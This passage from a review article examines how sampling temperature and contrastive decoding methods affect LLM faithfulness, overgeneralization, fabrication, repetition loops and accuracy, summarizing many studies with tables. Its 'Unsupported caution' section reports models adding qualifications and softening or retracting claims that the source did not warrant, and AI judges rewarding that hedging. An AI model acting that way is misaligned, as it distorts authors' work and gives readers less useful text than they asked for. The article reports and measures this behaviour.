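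It is also unclear whether the coefficient controls for which model wrote each summary. Peters and Chin-Yee ran two regressions on the abstracts. The first treated all the models as one group, while the second separated them and allowed the effect of temperature to differ between models. The table of coefficients does not specify which regression produced −1.432, but the other published statistics narrow the possibilities.

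In the second regression, the overall test for temperature has an F value of 4.21, based on two comparisons between settings. The t value of either comparison (its coefficient divided by its standard error) cannot exceed about 2.9 in size, because its square cannot exceed 2 × 4.21. The published coefficient has a t value of −3.84, so it cannot be the effect that this test measured. It must be either the estimate from the first regression, which ignores differences between models, or the second regression's estimate for a single reference model. Either way, it is not an average effect based on comparing each model with itself.

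If the 76% drop in odds comes from the first regression, a different mix of models at T = 0 could account for some of it. Suppose temperature had no effect, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo ran at T = 0. With the simple prompt at T = 0.7, those two wrote broad conclusions for an average of 42% of medical abstracts, compared with 49% for all five models. The odds of a broad conclusion would then appear 23% lower at T = 0. If the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 instead, the odds would appear 62% lower. Both figures are below 76%, so the mix of models may not explain the whole drop, but it could explain much of it.

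If the coefficient instead describes one reference model, the mix of models is not a problem, but the result may not apply to the other models. Peters and Chin-Yee have published their data, so it should be possible to compare the same model on the same abstracts at both settings.

The size of the temperature effect relative to the other factors depends on which statistic is used:

| Change | Odds of a broad conclusion | F value for the factor |
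|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 instead of Claude 2 | 44 times higher | 39.58 |
| Accuracy prompt instead of simple prompt | 1.9 times higher | 17.10 |
| T = 0 instead of T = 0.7 | 4.2 times lower | 4.21 |

Temperature has a larger effect than the prompt when measured by odds, but its F value is the lowest, which means the evidence for its effect is the weakest. The choice of model ranks first on both measures. Results also varied when the same test was repeated. In three rounds with the same full-length articles, ChatGPT-4's odds of a broad conclusion were 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0 times those of the articles themselves. This variation is a reason for caution about a temperature effect estimated from 400 summaries.

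Even if the drop is real, it does not show that greedy decoding generally preserves a finding's limits. Low temperature favors whichever wording was already more probable. With the simple prompt at T = 0.7, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 wrote restricted summaries for most medical abstracts, so a drop at T = 0 would be unsurprising for them. A drop is also possible for Llama 3.3, which wrote broad summaries 89% of the time, because one broad claim is enough to label a whole summary generalized. If each summary makes five independent claims, each with a 36% chance of being broad, about 89% of summaries will contain at least one broad claim, but greedy decoding could still choose the more probable narrow wording for all five.

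For the same reason, longer summaries have more chances to be labeled generalized, and the regressions did not adjust for length.

Another possible explanation for the drop is that models copy more at T = 0. The abstract is in the prompt, so a model may give high probability to repeating a phrase such as "was superior to placebo", past tense included. If so, low temperature would help most when the source states its limits next to the finding, and less with full articles, where the number of participants may be many pages away from the conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their T = 0 comparison only on abstracts.

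### Temperature in other summarizing and rewriting tasks

Researchers often assume that a low temperature makes summaries more faithful. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), for example, started from a temperature of 0.4 because a summary should not change the information in the text. Most experiments that vary the temperature don't measure scope, and their results depend heavily on the task and the model.

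Low temperature has its clearest benefit when a model rewrites a text repeatedly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had a Llama model translate 30 news documents back and forth between English and French, at five temperatures from almost 0 to 1. At the lowest temperature, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At T = 1 it fell fastest and kept falling. This supports the suppression hypothesis, but repetition may exaggerate the benefit compared with writing a single summary, which involves only one round. Once a near-greedy model produces a text that translates back into itself, later rounds change nothing, whereas random sampling can introduce a new error in every round.

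*Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) also found that the factual consistency of Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules fell as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The model had to supply chemical knowledge to write them, so the task is closer to answering questions than to summarizing a text.

Temperature had much smaller effects when models corrected a text. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* had models correct transcripts of spoken nursing notes and compared the results with the original written notes. Temperature made little difference for four Claude models and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o did best at T = 0.6, with slightly but significantly fewer wrong characters than at T = 0. The difference was too small to matter much in practice, but it does not support a general rule of setting the temperature to 0 for medical text.

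Summaries vary more at higher temperatures, though more varied summaries are not necessarily less accurate. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) had GPT-4o summarize the same material repeatedly. The average similarity between summaries, where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.96 at T = 0.1, 0.85 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 1.

Newer models still have trouble with faithfulness. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from science news to EU law. People who did not know the source of each summary ranked the human one above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. They rated the human summaries more faithful and informative, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Human summaries remained ahead on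 faithfulness and informativeness when Liu and colleagues changed the prompt and the temperature.

Their analysis of language is also relevant to scope. On all five datasets, the models used fewer modifiers per noun phrase than the human writers did. The overall pattern of differences was the same at T = 0.3 and T = 0.7, which suggests that the sparser style is not specific to one temperature. Many of a finding's limits are expressed as modifiers, such as "with type 2 diabetes" in "youths with type 2 diabetes". However, Liu and colleagues did not check which modifiers were missing, so this is only indirect evidence that models drop qualifiers.

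Models also add claims that the source doesn't support. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and such claims were the main fault in all three models' summaries. A score based only on generics, tense shifts and recommendations could miss a false claim about a trial if the claim was specific and in the past tense.

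Earlier research on summarization focused on beam search. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that this research found beam search generally more factual than greedy decoding, and especially more factual than random sampling. Recent models often use sampling instead, so those comparisons are now mainly of historical interest.

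### Whether broader wording is a fault

Much of this evidence depends on treating a broader claim as an error, which is open to dispute. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means as well as repeat it. Scientists generalize too, especially in the discussion sections of their papers, and Grawitch considers many of the changes the study counts as errors milder than the generalizations in those sections. In the coffee example, changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" would be enough to label a summary generalized, though few readers would feel misled by it.

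Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generics can be justified and useful, but they argue that when someone asks only for a summary, it should be judged against the source text. Researchers may have had reasons for choosing narrow wording, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell that the model has changed it. This argument is persuasive for summary requests but weaker when a user asks what a study means for patients, because answering that requires some generalization.

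Grawitch also objects that abstracts are unusually cautious and so set an unfair standard. The study's counts support this for the medical journals, where 20% of abstracts contained a broad conclusion, but not for the multidisciplinary ones, where 88% did. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) found evidence against the objection. It used an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, abstracts stated the result more strongly than discussion sections did. These are one model's ratings of one publisher's journals, and they measure the strength of claims rather than their scope. Still, they show that a summary can be faithful to an abstract and overstate the paper.

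Wording affects how people judge a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Depending on the survey version, each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it. Laypeople judged generics more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" may therefore convey a broader claim to the public than intended.

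ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the generics even higher, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. The researchers treat the models' ratings as evidence of learned associations, without attributing beliefs to the models. If a model associates generic wording with strong evidence, that might help explain why it writes so many generics. But the experiment did not test whether a model's ratings of sentences predict how it phrases its own.

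### Unsupported caution

Summaries can also be too narrow. With the simple prompt, Claude 2 broadened the claims of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13, so its net score was near zero even though 23 summaries changed the scope. A model that put every claim in the past tense and never made a recommendation would score very well on Peters and Chin-Yee's net measure, even if the original papers justified general conclusions. Narrowing was much rarer than broadening for most of the models they tested, but recent OpenAI models often narrow claims when they revise papers.

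Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT's release. They gave each model only the paragraph and a note on which part of the paper it came from, and asked for a version that would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications with no basis in the original paragraph and tracked what happened to each of its claims.

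| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analyzing results | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected claims the authors had overstated. But most of the added qualifications they checked were of no use to a careful reader.

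The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how many unsupported qualifications the models added. When asked only to polish the text, they added no more than the authors had. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as when asked to prepare the text for peer review. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, asking for accuracy led most models to make broader claims. That experiment tested summarizing rather than revising, but the results show that asking for accuracy does not have a consistent effect on scope.

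Lowering the temperature might not correct this kind of error. GPT-6 Astra added an unsupported qualification to almost every paragraph that analyzed results, so the first words of one may often be the most probable continuation.

Choosing a prompt or temperature by its score from an AI judge could make the problem worse by favoring qualifications that people don't need. Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and lower scores once only the qualifications were removed. In a small test, human readers found the same revisions harder to read.

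## Temperature sweeps on factual questions

Factual questions are easier to score than summaries because each one has a known answer. In most sweeps from 2025 and 2026, accuracy changed by only a few points between T = 0 and T = 1, much less than it varied between models. Temperature mattered more at the extremes, where greedy decoding made some models repeat themselves endlessly and temperatures well above 1 made some incoherent.

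### Questions about things that do not exist

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) describes the largest of these sweeps, which he ran for the company Kamiwaza AI. It covered 35 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. Roig filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. Every question therefore had a known answer, and a program could grade the responses.

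Some questions were deliberately about an entity that did not appear in the documents, or a detail that a particular document left out, so any specific answer was a fabrication. The table shows the lowest fabrication rates, with each model run at its best temperature. Fewer models could handle the longer sets of documents, so the rows do not all cover the same models.

| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
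|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens (32K) | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128K | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200K | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

At 32K tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions, even at its best setting. How well a model found real facts did not reliably predict how often it invented them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of ordinary single-document questions correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions and GLM to 3.4%.

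Temperature affected accuracy much less than the choice of model did. At 32K tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by over 70 points (97.4% against 24.8%). A few models were more sensitive to temperature, such as Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy varied by 8.8 points. The 2-point figure compares each model's best and worst temperatures, whichever those were, although Roig later describes it as the advantage of T = 0.

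These results are evidence against the suppression hypothesis, at least for this kind of question. At T = 0, DeepSeek V3 still fabricated answers to about 29% of the trap questions, and Qwen3 235B did so for more than 20%. In those cases, the most probable first words led to an invented answer, as in the "Moreover" example.

### How often T = 0 came out best

Roig also concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, based on a count across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The fabrication rate was lowest at T = 0 in 42 combinations (47%) and at a higher temperature in the other 48 (53%).

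T = 0 did best in 42 of the 90 combinations and a higher temperature did best in the other 48, but "a higher temperature" covers three settings, which averaged 16 wins each. Another setting could have matched T = 0 only by taking almost all of those 48. If temperature had no effect and the differences were pure noise, each of the four settings would do best in 22 or 23 combinations, and T = 0 did so nearly twice as often. The count therefore does not show that T = 0 is worse than the alternatives.

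It is not strong evidence that T = 0 is better, either. The 25% benchmark is appropriate only if the four settings are interchangeable, but T = 0 is at one end of the range. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the combinations and fell steadily in the other half, T = 0 and T = 1 would each be best half of the time, even if neither was better on average. The observed 47% is close to that.

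The 90 combinations are also not independent. They cover only 72 different pairings of the 35 models with the three document lengths, and the other 18 repeat a pairing on different hardware. Some of the models are closely related, including two versions of Qwen3 235B that differ only in numerical precision. A significance test that treated the 90 combinations as independent would overstate the evidence.

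The wins were also usually tiny, which a count doesn't show. Roig's tables list each model's fabrication rate at the setting that gave it the highest accuracy, and its lowest rate at any setting. At 32K tokens, the two rates were identical for 14 of the 35 models. The median difference was 0.2 points, and the largest was 3.5, for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the apparent gains from choosing a temperature to reduce fabrication are smaller than the 2.4-point gap between two servers with the same hardware, where Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.0% and 21.6% of the time, both at T = 0.

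Comparing each model directly at T = 0 and T = 1 would test the claim better. The published examples don't all favor higher temperatures. On one type of hardware, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate at 128K tokens rose from 7.7% at T = 0 to 9.8% at T = 1.

### Repetition loops

Roig's clearest finding about temperature is that, with long documents, the share of responses that never finished almost always fell as the temperature rose. Roig counted a response as one of these "loops" if it reached the maximum length. Loop rates were substantial with long documents, but few models looped with short ones.

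| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32K | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

The paper's headline figure, a loop rate 48 times higher at T = 0 than at T = 1, comes from GLM 4.7, which had low loop rates at both temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B is the more serious case in practice, because it failed to complete about one answer in seven at T = 0.

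Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop as long as the token that continues it remains the most probable. Suppose that at T = 1 this token has a probability of 0.98 at each step, and a single alternative that would end the loop has 0.02. The chance that the model is still looping after 200 tokens is then 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. At T = 0.5, the alternative's probability falls to about 0.0004, and the chance of still looping is 92%, compared with 100% under greedy decoding.

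Repetition usually makes further repetition more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2, although the growing text could in principle change the ranking and end the loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) notes that when the loop doesn't end this way, the text continues until a length limit stops it.

In their study of reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of its responses to contest problems, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

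Some of these loops repeated a reasoning mistake as well as a phrase. In one problem about numbers divisible by 22, the model made an error, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same error several more times. Pipis and colleagues attribute such cases to small errors in the learned probabilities that recur whenever the model faces a similar choice. Greedy decoding then makes the same wrong choice each time, although another option was almost as probable.

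*VeriFact* (2025), a method for checking facts in long answers, used a temperature of 1 for every model because greedy decoding (T = 0) made some of them repetitive. Its results therefore can't show whether greedy decoding would have produced fewer false statements.

### Smaller sweeps between 0 and 1

Earlier studies also found that temperature hardly affects accuracy in this range. Renze and Guven reported in 2024 that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no effect on accuracy on multiple-choice problems, according to La Rosa's *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026). Later studies extended the result to newer models and other kinds of question.

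One of the best controlled temperature sweeps uses obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about such facts, including the reported birth date of Mother Teresa, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. The models had no documents to consult and were told to give every value they remembered. An answer counted as complete if it included all the accepted values, partial if it included only some, and failed if it included none or gave a wrong one.

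Four models answered every question at T = 0 and T = 1, with all other settings unchanged. The table shows the rate of complete answers at T = 1 and the changes, in percentage points, at T = 0.

| Model | Complete at T = 1 | Change in complete | Change in partial | Change in failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.7% | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.0% | −0.2 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | −0.2 | +1.6 | −1.4 |
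| Gemma-4-31B | 11.8% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.9 |

None of the changes in complete recall was statistically significant. In three of the four models, T = 0 gave slightly fewer failed answers and slightly more partial ones. We would expect this pattern of fewer errors and more omissions if both hypotheses were true. But the changes are small, Gemma showed the opposite, and Pan and colleagues report significance tests only for complete recall. Turning on step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect, raising GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall by about 13 points.

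Temperature also had little effect on most models in a study of medical questions. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (September 2026) gave four small models each question with relevant text. They broke each answer into simple statements linking two things, then scored the answer's similarity to a reference answer and to the supplied text from 0 to 1. For Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, similarity to the reference answer changed by less than 0.02 between T = 0 and T = 1.

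Falcon-7B was the exception. The similarity of its answers to the reference answers fell from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1 on consumer health questions, and from 0.45 to 0.39 on biomedical research questions. It was also the only one of the four models that the study did not describe as instruction-tuned, which may explain the difference. Similarity to the supplied text fell from T = 0 to T = 1 for all four models on both sets of questions. These drops were mostly small, but they give low temperature a slight advantage on faithfulness.

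A July 2026 temperature sweep on rewriting résumés is too noisy to show which temperature works best. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano adapt 25 invented résumés to job descriptions and counted unsupported changes with a program, such as cloud services that the original never mentioned. Without safeguards, the average number of unsupported changes per résumé was 2.48 at T = 0, 2.12 at T = 0.3, 1.72 at T = 0.7 and 1.80 at T = 1. The average was lower at every temperature above 0, but the standard deviations ranged from 2.89 to 3.84, larger than any of the averages, and the 95% confidence interval at T = 0 ran from about 1 to 4.

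With all the safeguards on, the average instead rose from 0.12 at T = 0 to 0.24 at T = 1, mainly because anachronisms rose from one to four, which is too few to establish a trend. In one of them, the model added experience with "vector databases for semantic search" to a bank analyst's job from 2017 to 2019, though Indukuri and Agrawal date these databases to 2022. Explicit instructions to preserve the original facts mattered more than temperature, cutting the average at T = 0 from 2.48 to zero.

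Results from medicine and biology are similarly mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* had two models convert clinical data to a standard format, with ten runs at each temperature. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 58.3% at T = 0 to 56.3% at T = 0.5 and 54.3% at T = 1. GPT-4o scored 76.5%, 73.2% and 76.8% at the same temperatures. The study did not test these differences for significance. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, Llama's overall fall and GPT-4o's dip at T = 0.5 are each about 2.7 standard errors. If the dip is real, GPT-4o's accuracy does not move steadily in one direction as temperature rises.

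*Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* asked models whether one gene activates or represses another. For some categories of question, accuracy was slightly lower at T = 0 than at the default temperature. For example, on pairs of genes that regulate each other, GPT-4o scored 44.5% at T = 0 and 45.2% at the default.

Two document studies also found little change. In *MemoReason* (2026), models did slightly better on factual questions than on matching fictitious ones, and that advantage changed by no more than 0.3 points between T = 0 and T = 1. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) asked two models to find contradictions in documents, combining several answers each time. Performance was about the same at T = 0.5 and T = 1, but when a document had no contradiction, the models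 generally extracted more sentences as supposed evidence at T = 1. This is a small sign of the effect that the suppression hypothesis predicts.

Low temperature does not guarantee the same answer every time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 difficult questions, based on appeals court cases that had divided the judges, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Each model answered every question 20 times at T = 0, and the answers sometimes changed between runs. In theory, greedy decoding should always produce the same text, but servers can carry out the same arithmetic in slightly different ways. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows may then differ.

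### Above T = 1

Temperatures above 1 can greatly reduce accuracy, often because the model never gives an answer. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models on school mathematics and on ten-option questions from 14 subjects, using 50 questions of each kind. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10.

In the six fragile models, the share of responses that ran out of space or contained no recognizable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed the same or fell. Responses that reached an answer at T = 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy responses to the same questions in three of the models and less accurate in the other three. Truncation sampling restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that stray low-probability tokens had disrupted the responses.

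Automatic grading can count this kind of collapse as factual error. On the mathematics problems, incoherent text usually contained a number somewhere, so the grading program counted it as a wrong answer. La Rosa had an AI model inspect a sample of responses that had reached the length limit. Of those from Llama 3.1 8B, all at T = 1.3 were incoherent, while all at T = 0.7 were sensible but too long. Some of the responses that Roig counted as loops may also have just been long.

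The more probability a model gives its answer, the higher the temperature can go before accuracy falls. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested models on retrieving 16 facts hidden in novels. At T = 1, plain sampling did about as well as truncation sampling, whatever the length of the text. At T = 1.5 with a million tokens of text, models retrieved 48% of the facts with plain sampling and 73% with min-p truncation.

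The study explains this by measuring the entropy of the answer's first token. With 8,000 tokens of text, the entropy was 0.02 nats, about the same as for a choice between two options with probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%. With a million tokens, it was 0.37 nats, which corresponds to about 88% and 12%. Raising the temperature has little effect on an almost certain answer but can easily change a less certain one.

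With other models and tasks, accuracy holds at higher temperatures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured a model's accuracy on forecasting questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to T = 1.6, then fell to 33% at T = 2, where 8% of responses lacked an answer in the required format. Agreement between repeated answers to the same question fell from 66% at T = 0.2 to 30% at T = 2, and had already dropped substantially well before accuracy began to fall.

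### Errors that are the most probable answer

Lowering the temperature removes improbable errors, but it makes a wrong answer more frequent when that answer is the model's most probable one. Common misconceptions are likely examples, because a false statement that many people repeat may appear often in the training data.

Suppose a weak model is asked to name the capital of Australia. At T = 1, it gives the common wrong answer, Sydney, a probability of 55%, the correct answer, Canberra, 40%, and Melbourne 5%. At T = 0.5, Melbourne's probability drops to about 0.5%, but Sydney's rises to 65%. Greedy decoding always outputs Sydney, so a user who asks again gets the same wrong answer and may take the repetition as a sign that the answer is reliable.

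Suppose that on a second question the correct answer has a probability of 0.55, a misconception 0.40 and a rare slip 0.05. The table shows the chance of a correct answer to each question.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception more probable than the truth | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Truth more probable than the misconception | 55% | 65% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 47.5% | 49.7% | 50% |

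The average improves by only 2.5 points, even though temperature completely changes the outcome for each question. This could explain why so many sweeps find so little. A flat average does not mean that the answers stay the same, as the forecasting results also show. It can mean that low temperature fixes about as many wrong answers as it locks in. (An average will also be flat if the model is almost certain of every answer, right or wrong.)

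Researchers have to follow individual questions across temperatures to distinguish these explanations. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) does this for questions about programming, mathematics and what characters believe, typically with 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. No comparable study has done this for questions about common misconceptions.

The choice of questions can also create an apparent trend. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly at T = 0. They report that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, by more than 60% in some cases, and present this as a contradiction of Renze and Guven. In the example above, the same selection would exclude the first question, on which accuracy rises from 0% at T = 0 to 40% at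 T = 1, and leave only the second, on which it falls from 100% to 55%.

Fastowski and colleagues chose this design to measure how consistently a model keeps its correct answers. It suits that purpose, and it showed that the larger models kept them better. It cannot show that a lower temperature makes a model more accurate overall, because with that selection accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

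In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, which considers industrial uses such as diagnosing faults in heating and cooling systems, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) argue that a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot prevent errors caused by missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. They therefore left the temperature alone and changed the prompt. When they added structured information about the equipment, a judge preferred the resulting answers in all 100 trials. However, the judge was the same model that wrote the answers, and it did not check them against the facts.

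The same reasoning applies to omissions. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* raises the concern that, at a low temperature, a model listing possible diagnoses may favor the most probable and omit rarer ones. Pan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models' recall of facts. They asked 32 models the price of the Freedom 251, an Indian smartphone. Almost all either gave the widely reported figure of about $4 or failed, and none gave both that figure and the less common one of $7.

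Models were more likely to give both accounts when more documents in a large collection of web text supported the less common one. An increase of one standard deviation in that support went with a rise of about 15 points in complete recall, far more than any difference between T = 0 and T = 1. This is a correlation, and the web text was only a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. But it suggests that leaving one account out comes mainly from what the models learned, which changing the temperature cannot alter.

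## Tests of decoding rules designed to improve accuracy

Temperature adjusts a single list of probabilities at each step. Researchers have designed decoding rules that use more information, such as a second prediction from the same model or a batch of alternative answers. These rules have worked best for making models follow a document that contradicts what they have memorized. An influential rule called DoLa was meant to make models more truthful, but its gains mostly disappeared when other researchers tried it on newer models. Few tests of these rules have measured the scope of claims.

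### Contrasting early and late layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally computes the probabilities for the next word from only the last layer's output. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed that early layers favor words that merely sound plausible, while later layers add factual knowledge. In their example, the model is asked for the capital of Washington state. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same across layers, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers.

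At each step, DoLa does the following:

1. It computes next-token probabilities from the last layer and from several earlier ones.
2. It picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
3. It discards tokens whose last-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. It divides each remaining token's last-layer probability by its earlier-layer probability, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

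Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1, and no other token passes the third step. Greedy decoding would pick "Seattle". Dividing each token's last-layer probability by its earlier-layer probability gives 1 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia", so DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 80%. Unlike a change in temperature, DoLa can reverse the ranking of tokens, so in principle it could correct a misconception that is the model's most probable answer.

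Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa with four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. DoLa raised the share of answers rated both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points, and decoding took 1% to 8% longer. But "I have no comment" counted as truthful, and DoLa made that reply much rarer. In the 33-billion-parameter model, it fell from 38.1% of answers to 8.2%, and the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. On a question about the effects of red shoes, for example, this model's response changed from declining to comment to stating that red shoes make it harder to hide.

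In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the multiple-choice part of the test on ten models. They also found that the original study had mistakenly scored answers by treating raw contrast scores as log-probabilities, which could favor an answer because of its length. The table shows the share of probability that some of the ten models assigned to true answers.

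| Model | Ordinary probabilities | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, as first reported | 41% | 64% |
| LLaMA 7B, corrected | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63% | 46% |

Only the original LLaMA and Pythia improved substantially. Da Silva and colleagues tracked probabilities through the layers to explain why the other models did not. They found that correct and incorrect answers became probable at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one did little to distinguish them.

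Two other studies found little benefit. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa had too little influence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to correct the errors it made under greedy decoding, and proposes contrasting the full model with a copy that skips eight middle layers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. One version corrected 22 of Mistral-7B's errors but made 16 of its correct answers wrong. Gentler versions spoiled fewer correct answers but corrected almost no errors.

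### Contrasting predictions with and without the source

Context-aware decoding is meant to improve faithfulness. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at each step, once with the source document in the prompt and once without it. They then favor the tokens that the document makes more probable:

new probability of token i ∝ pᵢ(with) × [pᵢ(with) ÷ pᵢ(without)]^α

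The number α sets the strength of the contrast, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In one of the paper's examples, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answers "Two". Suppose "Two" has a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.9 without it, and "Three" has 0.4 and 0.1. At α = 1 their scores are 0.4 and 1.6, so the probability of "Three" rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

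Shi and colleagues tested eight models on news summaries. On one set of articles, LLaMA-30B's score from an automatic factuality checker rose from 76.8 to 87.8. They compared the method with top-p sampling, not greedy decoding, so the result does not show how much of the gain a lower temperature would have produced. They used greedy decoding for questions whose documents they had altered to contradict the model's memory, and LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%.

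*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, November 2026) confirmed the benefit on newer models but also found a drawback. The study tested six models on passages that contradicted well-known facts and on ordinary passages. The scores are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Decoding rule | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Sampling at a lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
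| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Lowering the temperature made almost no difference. Context-aware decoding did much better on contradicting passages. It did worse on ordinary ones because it does not raise the probability of a correct answer that is already likely without the passage. One passage stated that the US hockey team won Olympic gold in 1960 and 1980. With ordinary sampling the model answered 1960, but with context-aware decoding it replied that the answer was "not provided".

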